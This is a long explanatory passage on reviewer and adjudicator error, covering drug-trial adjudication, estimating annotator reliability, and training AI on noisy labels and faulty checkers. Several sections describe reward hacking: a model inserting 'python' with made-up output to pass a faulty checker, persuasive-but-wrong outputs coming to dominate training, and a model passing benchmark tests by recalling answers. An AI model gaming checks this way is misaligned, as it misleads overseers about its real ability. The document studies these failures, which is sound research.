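Kahan and colleagues simulated both effects, starting from three adjudicators with 20% error rates and a correlation of 0.50. When they vote separately, their majority is wrong 18.4% of the time, as in the first table. If discussion cuts each person's error rate to 19% but raises the correlation to 0.90, the majority is wrong about 19% of the time, slightly more often than without discussion. If it cuts individual error rates to 18% instead, the majority is wrong about 18% of the time, so discussion barely helps. The researchers chose the size of each effect, so the simulation doesn't show which result a real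 committee would resemble.

A developer can test whether discussion improves verdicts by having reviewers record separate verdicts before they talk and final ones afterwards, on cases with known answers. The discussions are worth the time if most changes are corrections, but not if reviewers mostly move towards the same colleague whether or not that colleague is right. Discussing only disputed cases takes less time but misses unanimous mistakes, so the developer should include some cases on which everyone agreed.

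### What each reviewer should record

A yes-or-no verdict hides how sure the reviewer was. The biostatistician Frank Harrell argues that studies should postpone forced choices for as long as possible. Harrell (2024), in *Adjudication and Statistical Efficiency*, ranks four ways of recording a panel's verdict, from most to least informative. Suppose three reviewers put the probability that a reply is unsafe at 95%, 45% and 40%:

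| Rank | What the developer keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The average probability | 0.60 |
| 2 | Whether the average exceeds a set level, here 0.50 | Unsafe |
| 3 | The share of reviewers who say "unsafe" when forced to choose | 1 in 3 |
| 4 | The majority of the forced choices | Safe |

The second and fourth methods give opposite answers from the same three opinions. Two reviewers leaned slightly towards "safe" and one was almost certain of "unsafe", but a majority vote counts a slight leaning as much as near-certainty.

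An analyst can use the 0.60 without rounding it. Harrell suggests making, say, ten copies of the data, marking the case positive with 60% probability in each, running the analysis on every copy and combining the results. If a study has only one reviewer, Harrell would at least let that person answer "uncertain".

The ranking is based on a statistical argument, not an experiment, and the order of the middle two methods is debatable. With 100 reviewers, the share who say "unsafe" shows whether they split 51–49 or 99–1, which a single verdict based on the average probability may not show. The first method also depends on reviewers meaning similar things by "95%", because an overconfident reviewer pulls the average further than a cautious one who knows more.

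Some of this can be corrected. In the DiagnosUs experiment, asking reviewers for probabilities reduced misses, but their average probabilities were still too low for the rare cancerous cells. Epping and colleagues adjusted these averages using the images with known answers. For example, if half of the images with an average of 0.30 show cancerous cells, 0.30 should become 0.50. Image classifiers trained on the adjusted labels detected rare cells better and gave more accurate probabilities.

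### Estimating reliability without known answers

Developers often have thousands of verdicts and hardly any known answers. They can still estimate how reliable each reviewer is if they assume that reviewers err independently. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to do this for errors in patients' records.

A simple case shows why it works. Suppose Ana is right with probability a and Ben with probability b, whether an answer is safe or unsafe. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

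agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

which rearranges to:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

A third reviewer, Cara, brings the total to three pairs, and so three equations for three unknown accuracies. Say Ana agrees with each of the others on 58% of answers, and Ben and Cara agree with each other on 52%. Then:

(2a − 1)² = (0.16 × 0.16) / 0.04 = 0.64

So Ana is right 90% of the time, and the same calculation gives 60% for Ben and Cara. The equations would also hold if Ana were right 10% of the time and Ben and Cara 40%, so we have to assume that reviewers generally do better than chance.

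These accuracies can overturn a majority. If half of all answers are unsafe and only Ana marks one unsafe, the probability that she is right is:

(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.80

The full method can handle more reviewers and error rates that differ by kind of case. The analyst starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority verdicts, and calculates each reviewer's error rates as if that guess were right. The analyst then uses those rates to calculate a new probability for every answer, uses the probabilities to update the error rates, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilize.

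Estimating each annotator's rates of misses and false alarms separately can make the combined labels more accurate. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators who missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. With three annotators per item, majority voting and voting weighted by each annotator's overall reliability both recovered 79.4% of the true labels. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates the two error rates separately, recovered 88.1%.

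### Two recent methods for training on unreliable labels

Standard preference training treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) proposes RGPO, a method that gives more weight to pairs on which reliable reviewers agree. It estimates reviewers' reliability using Dawid and Skene's approach, infers which answer in each pair was better, and drops the pairs it classes as ties.

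On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, this raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%. Among the remaining pairs, disagreement lowers a pair's weight only moderately. If five reviewers are equally reliable, the formula behind one of the main results gives a 3–2 pair a weight of 0.51 and a 5–0 pair a weight of 0.88, so the disputed pair still counts more than half as much as the unanimous one.

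Huang and colleagues tested RGPO by adding it to several standard training methods. With one method, a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate against a reference model rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. The largest gain in this win rate in MultiPref, from 73.1% to 80.1%, came with a different model and training method. On a second benchmark, scores fell slightly in two of twelve comparisons. When the researchers kept the weighting but removed the reliability estimates, the Llama model's win rate was 35.8%, so its gain came mostly from choosing better pairs.

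RE-PO, the method in Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), *RE-PO*, also uses the opinion of the model in training. If p is the probability that the model currently gives to the reviewer's choice being better, and q is the reviewer's estimated reliability, then:

probability that the label is right = p × q / (p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q))

The developer trains on this probability instead of treating the label as certain. On MultiPref, the adjusted win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model. The largest gain across all tests was 7.0 percentage points.

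Using the model being trained to help estimate its reviewers' reliability is risky. Suppose a reviewer with an estimated reliability of 80% rejects a flattering answer, and the model gives that choice only a 10% chance of being right. The formula puts the label's chance of being right at 31%. Training still moves the model towards the reviewer's verdict, but the target is 31% instead of 100%, so the correction is much weaker than in standard training. The low figure also lowers the reviewer's estimated reliability, which is the average of these probabilities over all of that reviewer's labels. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method might fail if the initial model were badly misaligned, though they saw no sign of this in their experiments.

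Neither set of win rates shows that the inferred labels are closer to the truth, because AI judges picked the winners and may share the majority's preferences. Cao and colleagues tested their reliability estimates by corrupting labels at known rates and checking that the estimates tracked those rates. But the noise was artificial, and the test doesn't show what happens when many reviewers make the same mistake.

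### When reviewers share their errors

Return to Ana, who is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Cara, who are right 60% of the time. Suppose Ben and Cara trained together and learned the same wrong rule, so they now agree on 75% of answers instead of 52%. Their accuracy hasn't changed, and each still agrees with Ana on 58%. The equations now give:

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
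| Ana | 90% | 61% |
| Ben | 60% | 85% |
| Cara | 60% | 85% |

Without known answers, we can't tell whether reviewers agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. A weighted vote would now give the two weaker reviewers more weight than Ana. Collecting more labels from people with the same training would make the wrong estimates more precise.

The same thing can happen with medical tests. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated four blood tests that tended to miss the same infected patients, plus a laboratory culture whose errors were independent. The culture correctly identified 99% of uninfected patients. An analysis that assumed all five tests erred independently underestimated this figure, and its 95% intervals contained the true value in only 8.3% of simulations. As with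 Ana, the analysis mistook some correct results for errors because they disagreed with a group that shared the same mistakes.

Models that allowed for the shared misses brought that coverage back to about 97%. But the analyst has to know roughly who shares errors with whom, and Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, warn that the usual statistical checks don't identify this reliably. They tried including every possible pair and using the data to determine which ones shared errors, which worked reasonably well in simple cases but had problems in complex ones.

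A panel's size can therefore be very misleading. For k reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of c, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges classified how pairs of sentences were related, and the majority answer from 100 people was treated as correct. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's method was slightly less accurate than a plain majority vote on this dataset (70.7% against 72.0%).

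Ten labels from a human panel amounted to an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but that estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, so it can't detect groups who share a habit. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that AI labelling often runs through a few companies, whose workers share policies, software and schedules. It describes correlated bias among these workers as plausible but unproven.

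The best protection against reviewer error is a set of cases whose answers come from a source other than the reviewers. For *Play Favorites* (2025), three trained annotators scored each AI output, and a more experienced team separately labelled 210 of the outputs. The annotators matched that team 91% of the time on average. This comparison is a useful check on carelessness and inexperience, but it could not reveal a mistake in the guidelines because both teams used the same ones. A drug reference, a working program or a specialist who has not seen the guidelines would be a more independent test.

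### Keeping the majority or keeping the split

If five reviewers split 3–2 over which of two outputs is better, the developer can train on the majority's choice or on the split itself. With the Bradley–Terry formula, a split label sets a target of 60% for the preferred output, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41 between the two outputs' scores. A majority label sets a target of 100%, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The easiest way to keep the split is to enter each vote as a separate example.

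Split labels suit questions of taste, where the 40% are not making a mistake, much better than questions of fact. If one reviewer in three overlooks the interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin, a split label trains the reward model to give the dangerous reply a one-in-three chance of being the better one, so the developer should correct the label. Weighting reviewers by reliability helps against carelessness, but it would also give less weight to a consistent minority view, such as that of the psychiatrist who wanted every chatbot to state that it was an AI.

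Small panels also measure opinion poorly. Three votes out of five are compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% support among similar reviewers, so a developer who wants to know how divided people are needs many more votes on at least some cases. And a label that records the split doesn't guarantee the minority much influence. A chatbot trained hard to maximise its score may still almost always give the answer that 60% prefer, because that answer scores higher, even if only slightly. Serving the other 40% would take a further decision, such as letting users choose the style of answer.

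The developer should store every original verdict with a code for the reviewer who gave it, whichever label it trains on, because nobody can recover the individual votes from a label that records only the majority verdict.

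## What reviewer errors do to a trial result and to a trained model

Some labels will be wrong however a developer combines its reviewers' votes. Drug trials also include wrong verdicts about individual patients, but their results are usually still valid because they depend more on the difference between two groups than on the accuracy of each verdict.

### Why a trial survives imperfect adjudicators

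Let p be the share of patients in one group who really had an event. Adjudicators miss some of these events and wrongly count some patients who had none, so the rate they measure is:

measured rate = false-positive rate + p × (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

If the error rates are the same in both groups, the first term cancels when statisticians subtract one group's rate from the other's:

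measured difference = true difference × (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

In an example from Kahan and colleagues, a true difference of 20 percentage points shrinks to 18 if both error rates are 5% and to 14 if both are 15%. The table gives more cases for a drug that cuts the event rate from 40% to 20%. The last column shows how many patients the trial would need to have the same chance of detecting the effect as with perfect verdicts.

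| Both error rates | Measured on placebo | Measured on the drug | Difference | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 1× |
| 5% | 41% | 23% | 18 points | 1.3× |
| 15% | 43% | 29% | 14 points | 2.3× |

Reviewer errors that are equally common in both arms of a trial make a good drug look less effective than it is, and the trial may miss a modest benefit. But they don't make a useless drug look effective on average, because a true difference of zero stays at zero.

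Reviewer errors can shrink a relative reduction much more than an absolute difference, especially when events are rare. Suppose the true rates are 4% and 2%, and reviewers misclassify 5% of events and 5% of non-events. The measured rates are then 8.6% and 6.8%. The difference falls only from 2 points to 1.8, but the relative reduction falls from 50% to 21% because most of the counted events are false positives.

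POINT, the trial of clopidogrel plus aspirin after a minor stroke, shows that adjudication can make little difference when the hospital doctors are blinded. The doctors counted 299 patients with one of the trial's main events, and the adjudicators counted 281. The adjudicators' count was about 6% lower in both groups, so the hazard ratio only changed from 0.76 to 0.75. Farrant and colleagues report less agreement on major bleeding (77.5%, against 90.7% for the main outcome). The hazard ratio for bleeding changed more, from 2.58 to 2.32, but the counts differed by only one patient, in the placebo group. Both ratios show that adding clopidogrel more than doubled the risk.

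Godolphin and colleagues also found that none of the stroke trials they examined would have reached a different result without central adjudication. This fits Cochrane's finding of no average effect and the similar totals from the two committees in TECOS. Adjudication cost about £2,300 for each verdict it changed, and two of the nine trials with cost data spent more than £100,000. The evidence is somewhat selective, since another 74 trials that might have qualified did not supply enough information, and half of the studies in the review were by its own authors.

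Godolphin and colleagues also describe simulations of how much error it would take to change a trial's result. In a trial of 5,000 patients, with events in 20% of them and a treatment that lowered the risk by 18%, doctors would have to misclassify 64.9% of events (13% of all patients), equally in both groups, before the trial missed the benefit. When the errors favoured one group, misclassifying roughly 2–6% of patients was enough to change the result in simulations based on five real trials.

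Still, unequal errors are more dangerous because even a few can produce an apparent effect where none exists, as in the example of the nurse. A trial of a useless drug might have 2,500 patients in each group, with 500 real events per group. If doctors who know which treatment each patient received miss 55 events in the drug group and none in the placebo group, they misclassify only 1.1% of all patients, but the drug appears to prevent 11% of events (p = 0.047).

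### Random mistakes in AI labels

The trial formula carries over to AI labels if the mistakes are random. Suppose a share p of careful reviewers would approve an answer, but a random fraction e of all verdicts gets reversed, perhaps because people press the wrong button. The recorded approval rate is then:

(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

With an error rate e of 20%, an answer that deserves 90% approval gets 74%, and one that deserves 70% gets 62%. The better answer still ranks first, as it will for any e below 50%. The developer can make up for the narrower gap by collecting more labels, but would need about four times as many to tell these two answers apart as reliably as with error-free reviewers. When e is 50%, every answer gets 50% approval, and above that the ranking reverses.

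The guarantee depends on e being the same for every answer. If the better answer is long and technical, reviewers might reverse 40% of their verdicts on it but only 5% on the simpler one. The better answer would then get 58% and the simpler one 68%, even though both error rates are below one half.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use the same formula for comparisons but let e depend on the pair. To test the consequences, they took two preference datasets, calculated a flipping probability for each pair from features such as the length of the answers, and reversed the labels of pairs that scored above 80%. They then trained a small model, Pythia-1B, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. The table shows how often the trained model ranked new pairs correctly; guessing would score 50%.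 FA-DPO, the researchers' own method, estimates how likely each label is to be reversed.

| Labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 68% | 62% | 59% | 55% | 52% |
| UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | 73% | 67% | 70% | 71% | 71% |
| HH Golden, DPO | 99% | 94% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| HH Golden, FA-DPO | 100% | 99% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

On HH Golden, the accuracy of ordinary DPO fell almost one for one with the share of reversed labels. One would expect this if the model had learned the wrong preference for the affected kind of pair, and more labels of the same sort wouldn't help.

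The effect on the model's writing was less regular. An AI judge compared the DPO model's answers with those of the model before preference training. On HH Golden, the DPO model's win rate fell from 87% to 34% when 10% of the labels were reversed. On UltraFeedback, it fell from 67% to 56% when a fifth were reversed, then rose to about 64% when more were reversed. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler, which found that a 10% increase in reversed labels could lower this kind of win rate by 30%.

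FA-DPO did so well partly because the researchers reversed labels using a rule of the same general form as the one it is designed to detect. It also relies on the model learning mostly correct preferences early in training. Real reviewers may be fooled by something harder to measure than length, such as an invented quotation, and the method might then have no feature it can use to detect the mistake.

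### Where measurements of training conflict

Most recent measurements of this kind come from maths and coding, where an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer and the model is rewarded for acceptance. Researchers prefer these tasks because they know the right answers and can add errors to the checker's verdicts at any rate they choose. The checker stands in for a human reviewer, although people won't always make the same mistakes.

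In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that the direction of training depends on the same factor as the trial result, which is one minus the sum of the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers the checker accepts) and the false negative rate (the share of right answers it rejects). If the factor is positive, right answers become more common. If it is zero, training makes no progress, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. They tested this by adding random errors while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

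| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Factor | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model still learned something from a checker that rejected 70% of correct programs, but it lost almost all its ability when trained with one slightly worse than chance. Accepting incorrect programs did slightly more harm than rejecting correct ones at the same error rate.

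Rad and colleagues argue that random errors affect how fast a model learns but not how well it eventually performs. Their experiment supports the claim about speed better than the claim about final performance. Every run stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have caught up.

Other studies differ on how much errors in the rewards harm a trained model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 of them. In one, a Qwen model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions scored 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed. Another study tested several models and found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points from random errors.

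Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that training on wrong answers makes models less accurate. Earlier researchers had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers to maths problems did nearly as well as one trained on right answers. Zhu and Kang rechecked that training set and removed the 16.4% of examples they couldn't confirm as wrong, most of which were correct answers in an unexpected form or valid alternatives. Training on the rest gave accuracy 8–10% lower than training on correct answers, and no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. Even 10% wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 1.5%.

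Zhu and Kang's second experiment is closer to human review because people had made the mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset in which people had translated questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 (62%). They trained five models on the original examples and on corrected versions. The original errors lowered accuracy by 5.7–12.1%.

Gupta and Joshi think most of the conflict comes from comparing different kinds of error. When rewards are reversed at random, the same mistake is rewarded only some of the time, whereas a wrong answer key rewards it every time. Zhu and Kang's wrong maths answers also came from the model they were training, so it was already likely to give them, and it received far more reward on the wrong answers than on the right ones.

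One reason the errors in 62% of the BIRD examples did not do more damage may be that a wrong key often matches none of the model's answers, so nothing is rewarded. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model's most common answer served as the key, and only 37% of the keys were right at the start. But 92% of the rewards were right, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong key either. By contrast, a reviewer who approves any convincing answer can reward many different wrong answers.

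All these results come from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. One Qwen model improved by 21.4 percentage points on a popular maths test when its rewards were completely random, so almost any reward can look useful with such a model. It may have improved because it had seen the test before.

### Mistakes that a model can learn to cause

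In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of random and systematic checker errors. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. With a correct checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Moderate random errors delayed this improvement but hardly changed the final accuracy.

Gupta and Joshi then made the checker accept any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", one model learned to begin with it and usually still did the sum. But once the checker was accepting nearly everything, training did little to improve the model further, and its final accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model learned to write what looked like a Python program, followed by made-up output.

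The checker's error rate before training would not have predicted this. Answers containing "python" can be rare at first, so an early test may find few mistakes. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that accepted wrong answers close to the right one. When they halved the accepted range by allowing only wrong answers that were too high, or only those that were too low, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start but the models ended up worse.

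Rejecting good answers did less harm. When the checker rejected everything in English, that initially included almost every correct answer. The Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese, and the OLMo model added repetitive words that confused the language-detection software. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

Reviewers in the Wen experiment approved wrong answers backed by invented evidence. No human reviewer would approve an arithmetic answer because it mentions Python, but a model can learn to supply invented evidence as easily as it can learn to add that word.

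### A small advantage repeated many times

Training can turn a slight preference for persuasive mistakes into a large problem. Consider a model that produces three kinds of output:

| Output | Share at the start | Approved by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 90% |
| Plainly bad | 18% | 10% |
| Persuasive but wrong | 2% | 95% |

In each round of training, every kind becomes more or less common in proportion to its approval:

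new share = old share × its approval rate / average approval rate

The average approval rate at the start is 75.7%. After one round, sound outputs rise from 80% to 95% of the total (0.80 × 0.90 / 0.757). Plainly bad outputs fall from 18% to 2.4%, while persuasive ones rise from 2% to 2.5%. The developer would reasonably be pleased with this result. The next table continues the calculation and adds the factor from the trial formula, computed for the model's outputs at each point.

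| Rounds | Sound | Persuasive but wrong | Approval | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 2% | 76% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 90% | −0.04 |
| 20 | 93% | 7% | 90% | −0.05 |
| 60 | 61% | 39% | 92% | −0.05 |
| 100 | 15% | 85% | 94% | −0.05 |

The reviewers are no worse in round 100 than at the start. At first they accept only 18.5% of unsound outputs, because most of those are plainly bad, and their factor of 0.72 is slightly better than that of the adjudicators with 15% error rates. Within three rounds, training removes nearly all the plainly bad outputs, so almost all the remaining unsound ones are persuasive. Reviewers approve 95% of these but only 90% of sound outputs. From then on, each round makes the model worse while approval keeps rising.

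Hiring more reviewers with the same weakness wouldn't help, but giving reviewers more time could. If they approved persuasive mistakes 88% of the time instead of 95%, these mistakes would become rarer each round and make up about 0.3% of outputs after 100 rounds. In this example, reviewers only need to approve persuasive mistakes less often than sound work, even if they still miss most of them.

This toy model resembles real training in one respect. Rad and colleagues show that a widely used training method also works like natural selection, with answers that score above average becoming more common. But a real model isn't limited to three fixed kinds of output. It might learn to solve the problems honestly, or find a trick that wasn't there at the start. A round also doesn't correspond to a set number of training steps, so the table is not a forecast that trouble begins at round four.

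A developer can also interrupt the process by collecting fresh labels on the model's current outputs, provided the reviewers have learned to recognise the trick or new reviewers don't share the weakness. Otherwise the fresh labels just continue the same training.

Limiting training also helps. In the example, stopping after three rounds gives the best model. Many developers instead penalise a model for straying too far from its original behaviour, and Rad and colleagues calculate that such a penalty makes training settle at an intermediate point. This prevents a complete collapse, but it doesn't correct misleading verdicts, and it also limits how much a model improves when its reviewers are right.

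In theory, independent checks can be surprisingly effective. Suppose an expert with the source documents decides a random tenth of the cases, rejecting every persuasive mistake and approving sound outputs as often as the other reviewers do. The overall approval rate for persuasive mistakes falls from 95% to 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%. Persuasive mistakes then die out in training because sound outputs are approved more often, at 90%.

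Egashira and colleagues tried something similar by switching to a correct checker at regular intervals. When training would otherwise have levelled off too early, using the correct checker for one step in ten was mostly enough. When the model would otherwise have collapsed, as with "python", the correct checker was needed for one step in two. The models still usually kept the habit that the faulty checker wrongly accepted, and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

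### Which uses can tolerate these errors

Comparing two AI systems is the use of human review most like a drug trial. Reviewers can make a good many mistakes without changing which system scores higher, as long as they make them at the same rate on both. If model A is sound 80% of the time and model B 70%, reviewers who misjudge 10% of sound outputs and 10% of unsound ones shrink the measured gap from 10 points to 8, but A still scores higher.

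Now suppose that B's developer trained it on these reviewers' verdicts, and as a result the reviewers accept 40% of its unsound outputs instead of 10%. They approve 74% of A's outputs and 75% of B's, so B wins even though it is the worse model. In a blinded trial, it is reasonable to assume that reviewers have the same error rates on both models. But when one model has been trained on the reviewers' verdicts, the developer has to check that assumption by testing the reviewers on known mistakes from each model.

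The problem can arise even if neither model has trained on the reviewers' verdicts, because stronger models tend to make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automatic checker without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from the strongest.

Training on labels can also work despite random mistakes, though it needs more data and the resulting model may be somewhat worse. But if reviewers approve one kind of wrong output more often than sound outputs, training reinforces that kind, however rare it is at the start. An average error rate can hide this problem completely. A developer should therefore collect known mistakes of different kinds, measure how often reviewers approve each kind, and repeat the test as the model changes.

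Reviewer error is least tolerable when reviewers screen individual outputs for danger. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers about chemistry would help someone make a weapon, and reviewers wrongly clear 15% of the dangerous answers and wrongly block 15% of the harmless ones. A drug trial with those error rates would still measure a 20-point effect as 14 points. In the chemistry case, 15 dangerous answers would reach users, and correct verdicts on other answers would not make up for them.

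If a second reviewer could also block answers and the two made mistakes independently, about two dangerous answers would get through instead of 15, but the number of harmless answers blocked would rise from 1,485 to about 2,750. If both reviewers missed the same dangerous answers, all 15 would still get through.

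## Testing human verdicts against later outcomes and proof

Agreement between reviewers can't reveal a mistake they share. When the two TECOS committees disagreed, their verdicts couldn't show which was right. Showing that a verdict is true requires evidence from outside the panel, such as what later happened to the patient or whether the program runs.

### Deaths after a rejected hospitalisation

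*Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* used later deaths as outside evidence. It pooled seven double-blind trials, which had 46,691 patients in total and were all sponsored by the drug company Novartis. Some trials enrolled people with heart failure, and others enrolled people with diabetes or at high risk of it. Blinded committees confirmed most of the cardiovascular deaths that site doctors reported, but rejected about 2,100 of the roughly 7,100 reported heart failure hospitalisations.

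If the committees were right to reject these cases, one might expect the patients to have done better than those who really had heart failure. The researchers compared deaths from any cause after each patient's first reported hospitalisation. The last three columns give deaths per 100 patient-years, the equivalent of following 100 patients for one year.

| Trial | Hospitalisations confirmed | After a confirmed one | After a rejected one | No hospitalisation |
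|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARADIGM-HF | 68.0% | 17.1 | 16.6 | 6.4 |
| ATMOSPHERE | 62.2% | 15.9 | 14.2 | 6.6 |
| PARAGON-HF | 69.2% | 9.8 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| ASTRONAUT | 80.0% | 36.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 |
| RELAX-AHF-2 | 88.0% | 41.0 | 35.8 | 21.7 |
| ALTITUDE | 61.6% | 10.9 | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| NAVIGATOR | 72.9% | 6.6 | 6.6 | 1.0 |

In PARADIGM-HF, the risk of death was 6.22 times as high for patients with a rejected hospitalisation as for patients with none, and 5.87 times as high for patients with a confirmed one. After the researchers adjusted for age, kidney function and other differences, the figures were 5.72 and 5.78.

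ASTRONAUT was the only trial with a clearly lower death rate after rejected hospitalisations than after confirmed ones, but only 18 patients died in the rejected group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one trial in 20, so finding one among seven isn't very surprising. A rough pooling of all seven trials puts the death rate 7% lower after a rejected hospitalisation than after a confirmed one, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% lower to 1% higher. Patients' risk of dying therefore differed little between hospitalisations the committee confirmed and those it rejected.

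One explanation is that the committees rejected real cases of heart failure because the paperwork was incomplete. In PARAGON-HF, nearly 92% of the rejections were due to missing documentation of the signs, symptoms or treatment that the definition required. Experts later judged the trial's cases again by looser criteria and counted many that had been rejected. This made the trial's borderline result statistically significant, and using the site doctors' verdicts did too.

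The other explanation is that the committees correctly applied a stricter definition. Death rates can't test this, because people with heart failure who are hospitalized for any reason are more likely to die afterwards. Suppose a patient with a weak heart is hospitalized with pneumonia, and the site doctor reports heart failure because the patient is breathless. The committee would be right to reject the report, but the patient would still have a higher risk of dying.

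The 92% figure explains why the committee rejected those cases, but it does not show whether the patients had heart failure. A better test is whether a drug that specifically treats heart failure prevents the rejected hospitalisations as well as the confirmed ones. If it does, many of the rejected ones were probably caused by heart failure. PARAGON-HF hints at this, because adding unrelated hospital stays would usually make a drug's benefit harder to detect, but a borderline result can also cross the significance threshold by luck.

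In these trials, the site doctors' verdicts gave more precise estimates of a drug's effect on hospitalisations than the committees' verdicts did, with a median gain of 23.6%. The committees' verdicts were slightly more precise for cardiovascular deaths. Several of the researchers work for Novartis, which would save money if regulators accepted trials without adjudication.

### When the answer key is wrong

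In AI testing, outside evidence sometimes shows that the model was right and its human markers were wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with answers supplied by the specialists who set them. Several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were initially marked wrong. When the specialists checked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and after they corrected these, all the disputed answers turned out to be right. Chandra and colleagues give the number of such cases only as "several". Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

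The specialists could settle these disputes because anyone with the right training can redo a calculation, whereas nobody can go back and examine a TECOS patient. However, an answer that matches an incorrect answer key may never be rechecked. Two people working independently are unlikely to reach the same wrong number, but some of the specialists had used AI tools for their own solutions and might have adopted a mistake that the tested models also make.

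The answer key can also be a set of software tests. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a reported bug to fix in an open-source project, then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

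They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that the problem never mentioned. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. One of these problems described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three faults. The remaining seven problems had other faults.

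The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. Still, even if all the others were sound, 82 faulty problems would be 16% of the full 500, more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated. OpenAI chose problems that its own model had failed, so it was more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, while a separate review by software engineers found 249. Some tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

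By then, the best model was passing 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. The AI-assisted review had kept only 531 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of those passes may have been incomplete fixes, and others may have been lucky guesses about requirements the tasks left out.

### Running the code

Even sound tests check only part of what makes code acceptable. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing changes. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported bug.

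The study shows that passing the tests is a weaker standard than a maintainer's approval. It does not show that the models were unable to meet the higher standard. They dated from 2024 and 2025 and had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer could have revised the change after feedback.

A model can also pass because it has seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem didn't ask for, and in its reasoning the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. The code passed, but that is weak evidence of how the model would do on a new problem.

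### Checking a proof

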